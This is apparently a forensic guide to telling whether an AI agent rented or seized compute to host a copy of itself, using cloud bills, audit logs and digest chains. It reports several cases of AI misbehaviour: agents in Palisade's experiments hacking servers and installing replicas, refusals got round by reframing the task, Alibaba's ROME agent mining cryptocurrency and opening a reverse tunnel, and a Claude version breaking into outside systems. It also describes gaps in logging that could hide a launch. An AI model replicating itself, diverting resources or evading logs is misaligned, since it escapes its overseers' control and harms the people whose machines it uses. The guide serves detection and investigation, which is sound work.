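| `SavingsPlanCoveredUsage` | Use covered by a spending commitment | Yes |
| `SavingsPlanNegation` | A negative charge that cancels the covered use | Only together with the row it cancels |
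| `RIFee` | The recurring fee for a reservation | No |
| `Credit` or `Refund` | Money taken off the bill | No |

In the 11-minute example, a $7.33 credit would bring the charge to zero. The credit would appear on its own row without an instance identifier, and the original row would still show 0.1833 hours of use. A report that totals charges by service and sorts them by cost would hide the machine, but sorting by hours of GPU use would reveal it.

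Machines covered by Reserved Instances are harder to spot. A customer commits to pay for a type of machine for one or three years in return for a lower price. When an instance uses the reservation, its billing row has the type `DiscountedUsage` and an unblended rate of zero. The reservation fee appears elsewhere and is due whether or not a machine runs. If a company has an unused GPU reservation and an agent launches a matching machine, the company's total bill may not change.

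The description on a discounted row can also name the wrong machine type. In an example from AWS, a `t2.micro` uses a reservation for the larger `t2.small`, and the description lists `t2.small`. An investigator who relies on the description will overestimate the machine's memory, so the usage type is a safer source.

AWS doesn't charge for ordinary incoming data, but its billing records can still list the gigabytes from a download of model weights on a row with a charge of zero. An investigator who removes all zero-cost rows would delete that evidence. AWS says that data-transfer rows have no resource identifier, so the time and region may be the only way to connect the download to a machine.

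The cost of a download also depends on its route. If a machine reaches the internet through a NAT gateway, a service that lets private machines make outgoing connections, AWS charges for each gigabyte that passes through the gateway in either direction. The account that the weights came from may also be charged. At an illustrative nine cents a gigabyte, moving 119 GB out of one cloud would add $10.71 to that account's bill. QuickPod, a smaller GPU cloud, charges $4 per terabyte for internet bandwidth, so the same file would cost about 48 cents if that rate covers incoming data.

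### Charges that outlast the machine

A charge doesn't always show that a machine was running. When a customer stops an EC2 instance, AWS stops charging for the instance but continues to charge for its disk. At an illustrative price of eight cents per GB-month, a 200 GB disk costs $16 a month, even if the machine ran for only 11 minutes. QuickPod also charges for storage on stopped machines, but not on destroyed ones.

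A disk charge can help an investigator because it shows that the disk still existed at the time of the charge. The installation logs and perhaps the weights might have survived on it. If the weights did survive, anyone with enough access could also restart the machine without downloading them again.

A bill can also include charges for computing capacity when no instance ran. AWS sells capacity reservations, which hold capacity for a customer's machines and cost about the same whether or not the customer uses them. Unlike a Reserved Instance fee, this charge can be measured in hours, so an investigator needs to check the usage type before treating those hours as running time.

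### Late and revised rows

According to AWS, charges in the billing report are estimates at first, and AWS updates the file at least once a day until it finalises them. Charges for a machine launched last night may not appear until later today, so an empty report this morning is not evidence that no machine ran.

The `bill/InvoiceId` column shows whether a row is final. It stays blank until AWS issues the invoice, and AWS may still change the report later to add refunds, credits or support fees. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Cost and Usage Reports*, customers can choose whether to refresh a closed report to include these changes, whereas Cost Explorer includes them automatically. Two people looking at the same month could therefore find different totals even if neither altered anything. It helps to save a dated copy of the report before comparing it with other records.

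Revisions to a bill normally change the amount charged more than the hours recorded. If a provider forgives a bill for stolen computing time, the refund appears as a negative charge but the row for the machine keeps its usage amount, so the hours are better evidence of what happened than the charges.

### Shared accounts and other people's bills

Many companies put several teams, programs and agents in one account. If the report has no resource identifiers, it will combine an agent's 11 minutes with the usage of other machines of the same type. If a team ran one such machine all day, the report would show 24.18 hours instead of 24, and even a careful reader might attribute the difference to a restart.

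Companies with several accounts often pay for them together, so the finance department's account may pay for a GPU instance that ran in another team's account. The `lineItem/UsageAccountId` column identifies the account that used the instance, and an investigator should check it before trying to find out who launched the instance.

When an intruder launches machines in someone else's account, the charges appear on the victim's bill. In AWS's mining case, the charges for the CRYPTO stack were good evidence that AWS had allocated machines, but they were billed to a victim who had nothing to do with the launch. The same would happen if an agent used a stolen key to host a replica. The bills of the agent's operator would show no charges for the replica, and the investigator would have to identify the other accounts whose credentials the agent had accessed.

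A card payment is hard to link to a particular machine. AWS usually charges a customer's card once a month for everything in the account, so the bank's record contains the cardholder, a date and a total but no instance identifier. If an agent uses a card its operator has already saved, the bank will have the same record as if the operator had launched the machine. A payment to a prepaid service can be easier to link, for example when a $25 card payment is followed a minute later by a GPU rental.

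### Smaller GPU clouds and decentralised markets

Many smaller GPU clouds ask customers to add money to a balance before renting. Decentralised markets such as io.net and Akash connect renters with independent GPU owners and usually accept cryptocurrency. Their records are less uniform than those of the large clouds, and an investigator may have to combine a list of rentals, a balance and a payment.

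On io.net, a customer can see details of each deployment and the containers or virtual machines inside it. According to *IO Credits*, a page of io.net's documentation, a separate ledger records purchases, deductions for use, and refunds, each with its type, amount, date, time and transaction ID. The page doesn't list a deployment ID among those details, so an investigator may have to match a payment to a machine by time and amount.

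Refunds also affect estimates of how long a machine ran. Suppose an agent pays $48 for 24 hours at $2 an hour and ends the deployment after two hours. io.net returns unused funds as credits, so the ledger might show a deduction of $48 and a refund of $44. The deduction alone would suggest that the machine ran for a full day. io.net also says that a customer who is short of money may get a small negative balance, for example up to $10, and five minutes to add funds, so a machine might run briefly before the customer pays for it.

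Plisio's *Akash Network Explained*, an article from a cryptocurrency payments company, describes how a renter on Akash publishes an order for compute, providers bid for it and the renter accepts a bid. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, records the lease and holds the renter's payment in escrow. Anyone can look up the lease, and the renter can't delete it as they might delete a log on their own machine. The renter's program runs on the provider's hardware, not on the blockchain, so the lease is good evidence that the renter was allocated compute but weak evidence of what they installed.

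A public lease contains a wallet address, not a person's name. Akash also lets customers pay by card through its website. According to Akash Network's *Billing & Credits*, the company converts dollars or USDC, a cryptocurrency token tied to the dollar, into Akash's own token in the background. Akash and its payment processor, Stripe, are therefore more likely than the blockchain to have records linking a card payment to a person.

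QuickPod has a more conventional invoice history and takes card payments through Stripe. Ryvion is a small Canadian service whose *Terms of Service* (2026) describes an unusual record, a digitally signed receipt for each completed job that gives the model, the machine that ran it, the jurisdiction and the time. A genuine receipt would help establish what ran, which an AWS bill can't do. But a replica that is still running might not have a receipt yet, and a model's name isn't enough to identify the agent that was using it.

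### Can an agent rent a GPU without an identity check?

A BlockEden.xyz post claims that agents can rent GPUs through io.net's Agent Cloud, which opened in March 2026, "without a single ticket, KYC form, or login". If this were true of the whole market, an agent with cryptocurrency could rent a machine without leaving a sign-up record.

io.net's own instructions don't support the claim about logins. *Agent Cloud*, the documentation page for the service, tells customers to get an API key from the io.net dashboard and give it to their agent. Somebody therefore has to open an account before the agent can rent anything. That somebody could perhaps be the agent, since io.net lets people register with an email address and a one-time code, and Mythos 5 managed to get a mailbox.

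The claim about payment is more accurate. Agent Cloud supports x402, a protocol that lets programs pay over the web. If the account doesn't have enough credits, io.net responds to a rental request with a price and a payment address. The agent sends that amount in USDC over Solana, a public blockchain, and repeats the request. No person has to approve the payment in the dashboard.

io.net's first reply has the status `payment_required`, which means that it has not yet allocated a machine. A transcript that ends there is evidence that the agent tried to rent one. If the agent pays, the transfer is public, and investigators can compare the address on the blockchain with the one in the transcript. Agents have to use the address from the current reply rather than an old one, which should make a match more convincing.

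The amount paid is a poor measure of how long the machine ran. In io.net's example, the agent has to send 3.82 USDC. Suppose it wants 12 hours at $2 an hour, which costs $24, and already has $20.30 in the account. It is $3.70 short, and a payment fee might bring the amount to $3.82. Dividing $3.82 by the hourly price gives less than two hours, although the agent bought 12. To get the right answer, an investigator also needs the account's balance before the payment.

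Other providers ask for more, at least in their written terms. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require renters on its small computing market to confirm an email address and phone number, upload government identification and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An agent could not honestly meet these terms by itself. NodeOps' *Terms of Service* require users to be adults with the legal capacity to make a contract. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that RunPod makes customers declare that they are not subject to sanctions.

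An agent renting compute for itself would break NodeOps' terms, but a rule about who may use a service doesn't verify who is using it. The provider could still accept the request and allocate a machine. A declaration to RunPod is a statement by the account holder, which may be false, and doesn't give an investigator a verified identity.

Akash is probably the best support for the broader claim. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, wrote in 2025 that people could sign up with only a wallet. But according to Akash's billing page, customers must verify an email address before adding funds through its website. The two sources may describe different ways of using the market or different versions of the website. An agent with its own wallet may be able to avoid the email check, but one that pays through the website leaves at least an email address.

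An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet still depends on people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, argues that a wallet lets an agent automate payments, but an administrator can still shut down the server it runs on. The survey also points out that programs already use ordinary financial services, so an agent doesn't need cryptocurrency to pay without a person approving each transaction.

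Many agent wallets will also have an identifiable owner. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced agent wallets that sit under a customer's main wallet and have a spending limit the customer sets. Cloudflare's records could link a payment from one of these wallets to the customer. If an agent controls a wallet directly, the first deposit may be the most useful transaction, because the money could have come from an exchange that had checked somebody's identity.

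## Machines obtained without renting them

If a complete search of the cloud accounts, cards and wallets that an agent could have used finds no launch, charge or payment, the agent probably didn't rent a machine. It could still have a replica running on a server it broke into, on GPUs its operator was already paying for, or on a stranger's television box.

Two of the six conditions, allocation and authorship, describe a rental. When an agent takes over a machine that somebody else rented, it causes no allocation, so it hasn't obtained compute in the strict sense. The other four conditions can still hold. An investigator who finds no rental should therefore report only that, and not that the agent had no compute, because it may still be using a machine it didn't rent.

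### Palisade's break-in experiment

Air and colleagues tested in detail whether an agent could put a replica on a machine it had hacked. Most of their runs used two containers on one GPU server, connected by a private network. The agent worked in the first container, and the second ran a website with one security flaw, which the researchers had planted (Euronews, 2026). They gave the agent the website's address and told it to take full control of the machine hosting the site and set up a working model there, but they did not describe the flaw.

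On the first website, one page calculated a login code for any username. An agent that found this page could get the administrator's code, log in and read the machine's SSH username and password from the admin page. It then had to copy the weights, install the vLLM inference server and get an answer from the model. The Qwen agents handed these last steps to a fresh agent, because one agent doing everything tended to run out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

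The researchers tracked eight milestones: finding the website, getting the login details, logging in, gaining full control, finding the weights, copying them, starting the server and getting an answer. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered. The table shows how many runs reached the later milestones.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Refused | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Started the server | Replica answered | Success rate without refusals |
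|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The published rates leave out runs where the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so although its published rate is 33 per cent, it produced a working copy in 15 per cent of all its runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, especially since the researchers could get round many of Qwen's refusals by describing the task as a security contest or a safety test. But the published rates overstate how often somebody who simply ran these prompts would have ended up with a copy.

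The paper's claim that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4 is less well supported. Twelve successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 20 to 50 per cent. The two agents also had different tasks, since the Qwen agent was copying a smaller model and could pass half the work to a second agent.

A log of a 119-gigabyte transfer, or even of a vLLM process on a hacked machine, is weak evidence that the replica worked. In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 started an inference server in 26 runs but got an answer in only six, and GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never got a server started.

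Claude Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs and produced a working copy in two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse. Since Opus 4 had already broken into these websites every time, nearly all the improvement was in installing the model.

The Claude and GPT agents were installing Qwen3.5-122B, so the 81 per cent does not measure how often Claude copied itself. One version of the instructions also required the agent to copy its own scaffold and connect it to the local model, which would make a partial replica. Another required Codex, a scaffold these agents were not using, so the result would have shared neither model nor scaffold with the original. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights and the scaffold they ran in.

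### Who rented the target machines

In the container tests, both containers were on a server that was already running, so nobody rented a machine when the agent made its copy. If a cloud provider owned that server, its records would show the researchers renting one machine before, during and after the experiment, at the same hourly charge.

In a second test, Air and colleagues rented four virtual machines themselves: one from HyperStack in Canada, two from Spheron in the United States and Finland, and one from JarvisLabs in India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and scaffold, passed on the prompt and started the copy. The copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

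The result is impressive, but it is only one completed chain. In the container tests, the researchers saved the successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and had them attack a new website. Leaving out refusals, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. At those rates, with one attempt at each step, a chain of three would succeed roughly once in a thousand tries. The agents in the four-country test also didn't have to find the next machine to attack, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name "target-1" led to the next one.

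The launch records for all four machines would presumably identify Palisade's accounts, since its researchers rented them. In a real attack, the same fields would identify the victims, who may have rented their machines months before the agent existed. The useful records for the Finnish machine would be spread out as follows.

| Condition | Best record | Who would hold it | What it could settle |
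|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Launch record | Provider and its customer | The provider allocated a machine, but to the customer |
| Capacity | Machine type in the launch record | Provider and its customer | One 80 GB GPU is enough for Qwen3.6-27B |
| Duration | Login and inference-server logs | Customer | How long the intruder used the machine |
| Authorship | Caller in the launch record | Provider and its customer | Not met, because the customer caused the launch |
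| Control | Website and login logs | Customer | Somebody exploited the flaw and logged in |
| Purpose | Agent's transcript; files on the disk | Whoever ran the attacking agent; customer | What the agent was told to install, and what it did install |

The bill is much less useful here than for a rental. It would show how long the Finnish machine ran, but the customer would have paid the same hourly price had it been idle. If the provider charges for outgoing data, the extra charge appears only when the replica sends its weights to the next machine, and it goes to the account the replica is sending from. At the nine cents a gigabyte used earlier, sending the model's 54 GB of weights would cost $4.86, which a customer could easily miss. The last machine in the chain would have no such charge.

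In a minority of successful runs, the agent realised that the model was public and downloaded the weights to the hacked machine from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine. The researchers hadn't suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. An investigator would then find no large transfer between the two machines, but Hugging Face might have a record of the download with the victim's IP address.

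### Weak targets and conspicuous transfers

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who warned about OpenClaw's exposed control pages, compares many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the research is valuable but expects the results would be far less alarming at a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their websites had no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests, and real websites rarely display an SSH password. The agents also knew which machine to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding a server that has suitable GPUs, is reachable from the internet and has a flaw the agent can exploit. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent could take over a company's server, but a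 better one to whether it could then install an inference server, since that job is much the same however the agent got in.

Another objection is that someone would notice the copying. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. The Palisade paper also lists large transfers, unusual GPU use and new vLLM processes as detectable. But the agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a search for one fixed pattern would miss some of them. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the paper cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

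A 119-gigabyte download would stand out on an accounting firm's web server, but that server is unlikely to have a GPU that could run the model. Companies that own GPU servers often download models of this size, so the traffic is least conspicuous on the machines most able to host a replica. This weakens the objection, but it is stronger for a company that keeps a list of the models it uses, because an unfamiliar one would be easy to spot.

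### Capacity that somebody is already paying for

An agent that already works on a machine with GPUs may not need to break into another one. Researchers at Alibaba described such a case in their technical report on ROME, an agent they trained by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Their cloud firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, and some of that traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running commands.

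The agent had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer reach back in. Its tasks required neither. The case fails the purpose condition because no replica was involved, and it fails the authorship condition because the researchers had arranged for the GPUs before the agent used them.

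A search of launch records would have found the training servers, which were properly rented for a legitimate purpose. The firewall's records showed that something on those servers was making suspicious connections, but those records alone were not enough to tell whether it was the agent or an intruder. The training records linked the connections to the agent. Together, the firewall and training records are good evidence that the agent could use the machines, which is the control condition.

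Diverting GPUs can cost money without adding a line to the bill. Suppose a team rents 64 GPUs at $5 an hour each for a training job that should take 100 hours, and an agent takes over two of them. If the work divides evenly, the other 62 need about 103 hours, and the total rises from $32,000 to about $33,000. The bill would show the same machines running for three hours longer, which most teams would attribute to a slow job. GPU monitoring or the list of running programs would be a better place to look for the diversion.

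A replica might be harder to catch than ROME's mining was, because it doesn't need to keep contacting a mining pool. A model in training is already on the servers, often with an inference server that produces its answers during training, so the agent could start another copy without downloading anything. If that copy made no outside connections, the firewall might not raise an alert.

### Inside a developer's own cluster

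The same problem exists on a larger scale inside AI companies, which run their own models on very large numbers of GPUs. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, concluded in 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments at all four AI companies it studied, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

The allocation condition isn't met, as with extra copies on a Kubernetes cluster that has room for them. Even if the company rents the cluster on a long contract, the provider's records may show only that the company had thousands of GPUs all year.

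The company's own scheduler provides the closest thing to a launch log. A scheduler is a program that divides a cluster's machines among the jobs people submit, and common ones such as Slurm can keep a history of each job. For example, if the history shows that a job was submitted at 01:10 and ran on eight GPUs from 03:25 to 09:25, the investigator can tell that it waited two and a quarter hours and then used 48 GPU-hours. For most models, these records and the GPU type are enough to establish whether the job had the capacity to run the model and for how long.

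The agent may share the username in that history with an engineer, just as it may share an access key. An agent can also start a copy inside a job that is already running, as it could have done on ROME's servers, so the scheduler records no new job. To find such a copy, the company would have to examine the programs running inside its jobs or the requests its models were answering.

### Television boxes and other household devices

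A replica could also run outside data centres. In a study for Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested two parts of this idea separately. In the first test, they ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

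The boxes could hold the model, but the replica was very slow. At one byte per parameter, each box would need about 1.7 GB for its share of the weights, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* says the boxes had 4 GB of memory. A 500-token reply would take 21 minutes. Every token depends on all 15 boxes, so if somebody unplugs one, the model stops until another box takes over the missing layers. The duration condition therefore has to hold for 15 machines at once.

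The second part tested whether an agent could spread through a network of eight Google Cloud nodes, each running a program that imitates an Android device. The agent moved between them through Android Debug Bridge, which lets a developer control a device from another computer. GLM-5.2 set up an inference server on all eight nodes in four of its five trials and on seven in the other.

Zhou and Freeman made the break-in trivial by leaving the debugging tool open without authentication. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that they describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The agent still had to move files and get a model running on each node, but the test provides almost no evidence about whether it could have got past a password.

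GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each node. Tom's Hardware fairly points out that a large model directed the spread in one experiment and small models set themselves up to run in others, but no small model did the whole job alone.

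Cybernews reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the test, so the stronger models that The Straits Times also credits were presumably closed ones. The smaller open models failed unless GLM-5.2 directed them. They could ask a larger model for help, but they couldn't make good use of that option.

At the time of the study, only models too big for the devices could finish the sequence. Anthropic projects that a model of around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026. The projection relies on past improvement in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general tests and so gives only indirect evidence about this specific task. The task was also easier than a real attack. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown a rogue system spreading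 across real household devices.

Speed would remain a problem even for a capable small model. Anthropic estimates from its measurements that, at the speed of the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a new copy and Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. A conventional computer worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

The study also considers a network as large as Kimwolf, a botnet (a group of hacked devices under one person's control) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a combined output equal to that of roughly 40 H100 GPUs. An agent with money could get the same output from five rented eight-GPU machines for $200 an hour at the price assumed earlier. Renting is so much more efficient that an investigator should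 still check cloud records first, but finding nothing there doesn't rule out the slower route of using hacked devices.

### Records of a replica in somebody's home

The emulated network had cloud records because it ran on Google's machines. Google's audit log would presumably contain launches by an Anthropic account, and its bill would show how long the nodes ran. The same spread across real television boxes would leave no launch or billing records, because their owners bought them in a shop. A sales receipt could show who owned a box, but it would contain nothing about the agent.

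The home's internet provider is more likely to have useful records. It knows which customer was using an internet address at a given time, and it may record how much data the customer sent or where the data went. Tom's Hardware expects a network of models split across devices to produce enormous traffic, because the devices have to download large files and then keep exchanging intermediate results. The provider's records could therefore help establish how long a device took part, though they could not prove what it was running, particularly if the traffic was encrypted.

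Internet providers have acted on this kind of information before, against Mirai, an earlier botnet of hacked household devices. When providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notification, according to figures from the Anthropic study that La Nouvelle Tribune reports. The second figure is high partly because Mirai stayed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. A replica that saved its weights to the device's storage could start again after a restart.

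An investigator would have to examine the box itself to settle the remaining conditions. Its model number indicates how much memory it has, and hence its capacity. Its storage might contain part of an AI model, the software that connects it to the other boxes and perhaps the agent's instructions, which would be evidence about control and purpose. But one box might hold only two of the AI model's 30 layers, so the investigator could need several boxes to identify the model.

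If the spread depended on a large model elsewhere, as it did in Anthropic's test, the machines would have to keep contacting that model's server. A model the size of GLM-5.2 needs a data-centre machine, so following those connections might lead the investigator to a rented instance with a launch record and a bill.

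## Missing, simulated and altered records

If an investigator searches a cloud account and finds no record of a launch, there may not have been one. But the agent could also have launched a machine in a region the search didn't cover, or so long ago that the provider has deleted the record. An empty search is stronger evidence that no launch happened when the search was more likely to have found one.

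### How much an empty search is worth

A search finds a launch only if the provider recorded it, somebody kept the record, and the investigator looked in the right place. The chance of finding a launch is therefore:

chance of finding it = chance of recording × chance of keeping × chance of searching

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the three chances are 99, 98 and 98 per cent, the search has a 95 per cent chance of finding a launch.

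The effect of an empty search is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that something happened with the chance that it didn't. Assume that there are no false hits, so that a search always comes up empty if there was no launch. Then:

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − chance of finding it)

An empty search divides the odds of a launch by 20 if the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding a launch that happened, but only by 2 if that chance was 50 per cent.

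If an investigator thinks it 80 per cent likely that a launch command in a transcript produced a machine, the odds are 4 to 1. If the investigator then searches for a record of the machine and finds none, the odds fall by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a record if the machine existed. If that chance was 95 per cent, the odds fall to 4 to 20, or about 17 per cent. If it was 50 per cent, they fall to 4 to 2, and a launch is still about 67 per cent likely.

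A second search of the same incomplete log doesn't halve the odds again, because it misses whatever the first one missed. A different record can help, such as a bill that covers the regions the log search left out. But if there is a one in ten chance that the agent used an account nobody knows about, even perfect searches of every known account can divide the odds by at most 10.

### Retention, coverage and delay

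AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all record machine launches by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a 90-day record of management events, which include requests to create, change or delete resources. Azure also keeps its default log for 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Google Cloud keeps its Admin Activity logs, which cover the creation of virtual machines, for 400 days. Customers can't turn these logs off, according to Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

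| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud Audit Logs | Azure activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records launches by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default retention for launches | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
| Usual delay | About 5 minutes on average | No figure in Google's overview | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Off by default | Data, network activity and Insights events | Most Data Access logs | Resource logs |
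| Scope of a basic search | One account in one region | One project, folder, organisation or billing account | One subscription |
| Way to keep records longer | A trail, which copies events to the customer's storage | A separate log bucket with a longer retention period | An export, for example to a workspace that can keep it for 12 years |

A Google project and an Azure subscription both play roughly the part of an AWS account.

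If an agent launched a machine on 10 January 2026 and an investigator began work 100 days later, on 20 April, the launch would no longer appear in the default records at AWS or Azure, but Google would keep its record until February 2027. Microsoft describes the activity log as the only place that stores who created a resource, so after 90 days the owner of an Azure machine may be unable to find out who launched it, even if it is still running.

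A search can also miss records that haven't arrived yet. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* doesn't guarantee the five-minute average delivery time, and if AWS can't reach the storage that a customer chose for a trail, it keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days. Google Cloud reported a median delay of 90 minutes during a fault in 2018, and customers who searched for the delayed entries got empty responses. An investigator in a live incident should repeat an empty search later the same day.

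Google warns that in rare cases events in Workspace, its office software, might never appear in the logs. Waiting for a missing record therefore doesn't always help, even with a well-run service.

### Gaps in what a search covers

A search of AWS's event history covers one account and one region, so checking five accounts in 20 regions for RunInstances takes 100 searches. Each search can filter on only one attribute besides time, so the investigator has to repeat all 100 for each other type of request that can start machines, such as CreateStack. CloudTrail Lake can search several regions and accounts together, but AWS announced in *CloudTrail Lake availability change* that it would close the service to new customers on 31 May 2026, and suggested CloudWatch, another AWS service, instead.

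A trail makes searching easier, but it may not cover every region. A trail created on the AWS website records all the regions enabled in the account, while one created from the command line records a single region unless the customer chooses otherwise. A company could therefore have two years of logs from Virginia but only the default 90 days from São Paulo, where an agent launched its machine.

Google's command-line tool returns only the last day of log entries by default, and the user has to add the `--freshness` setting to see older ones. When an automatic scaling rule adds machines to a group, Google records this in the System Event log instead of the Admin Activity log, so an investigator needs to search both. An investigator can also miss entries for lack of permission, since Google's basic Logs Viewer role doesn't allow users to read most Data Access logs.

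The hardest records to find are those of accounts the investigator doesn't know about. An AWS organisation can set up a trail that covers all its accounts and that the individual accounts can't modify or delete, but the trail won't include accounts outside the organisation. Azure records the creation of a subscription in a separate log for the whole organisation, so an investigator who searches only the logs of existing subscriptions could miss a new one. To find an account with no link to the organisation, the investigator has to search the agent's transcript for account numbers and keys, and network records for connections to cloud providers.

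Some event types are not logged by default. This seldom hides a launch, but it can hide how the agent prepared for it. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists activity on files in Amazon's S3 storage among the data events, which an ordinary trail does not record, so an agent could copy weights from S3 without leaving an entry there. Azure's resource logs cover reading a password from its key store, and Google's Data Access logs cover requests that an agent makes through Google's MCP servers. If the customer never turned these logs on, a missing entry has no value as evidence.

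### Checking whether anyone changed the files

Customers can't edit the default histories at AWS and Azure, but older evidence usually comes from copies that customers store themselves. Anyone with enough access to that storage can change or delete the copies. AWS offers log file integrity validation to detect this.

The method depends on hashes, which are short codes calculated from the contents of files. Changing one character of a file produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail calculates a hash for each log file it delivers. Every hour, it also produces a digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes.

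AWS signs the digest with a private key, and the investigator can check the signature with the matching public key. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digests form a chain.

| What somebody did to the stored files | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edited a log file | Its hash doesn't match the one in the digest |
| Deleted a log file | The digest lists a file that is missing |
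| Edited a digest | Its signature isn't valid |
| Deleted a digest | The next digest refers to one that is missing |

Deleting the latest digest leaves no gap in the chain, because no later digest refers to it yet. An investigator should therefore check that the chain continues to the end of the period in question.

AWS's `validate-logs` command starts with the newest digest and works backwards. In AWS's sample output, 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid. The command can't check the log files listed in an invalid digest, so the 63 presumably exclude them, and about an hour of activity remains unverified even though the output shows no invalid log files.

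The command works only on files in the place where AWS delivered them, and it checks one region at a time. To check downloaded logs sent by a company, an investigator would need access to the original storage or their own checking tool.

Digests can also support a finding that nothing happened. CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour, even when there was no activity to log. In an example from AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the digest for 17:01 to 18:01 on 20 August 2015 lists no log files. This is better evidence than an empty folder, because somebody could have deleted the folder's contents. But the times refer to when AWS delivered the log files, so a launch at 17:58 could be in the next digest. The investigator should also look for "backfill" digests, which AWS issues for log files that missed the original digests because of processing delays.

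A valid chain of digests establishes that the log files are the ones AWS delivered, but not that the trail covered the right region or event types, or that a particular agent was using the credential in a record. It also doesn't cover periods when validation was off. In AWS's example, a customer who turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January has no digests for the log files from those eight days. Validation is on by default for trails that customers create on the website, but AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* shows that command-line users have to turn it on.

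Interfering with logging usually leaves signs. CloudTrail records requests to stop or delete a trail as management events. When logging restarts with validation on, the fields for the previous digest's details are blank in the first new digest. The cause may be innocent, such as an engineer replacing an old trail or a mistake in the storage permissions that blocked delivery. The digest chain can also appear broken for a while if AWS redelivers digests out of order, so the investigator should check the trail's status for delivery errors before suspecting anyone.

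Stopping or deleting a trail doesn't hide a launch from AWS's default event history, which continues to cover the last 90 days of activity. If an agent stopped the trail at 02:00 and launched a machine at 02:05, the event history would include both requests. An investigator who finds a gap in the stored files should search the event history for the same period while it is still available.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

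Searches of transcripts can fail in the same ways as searches of logs. Anthropic found the PyPI case and two other incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests in which models also had internet access.

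Anthropic discovered the missing set in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The first scan could not have found this incident, however well it recognised break-ins, because it never examined the transcript.

Anthropic doesn't report that the January test involved a rented machine. If it had, the delay would have mattered, because by August the launch would no longer have been in the default records at AWS or Azure. The transcript would still have contained the launch command, but an investigator might not have been able to confirm that the provider allocated anything.

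After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from other evaluations and from training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, with signs of internet access such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

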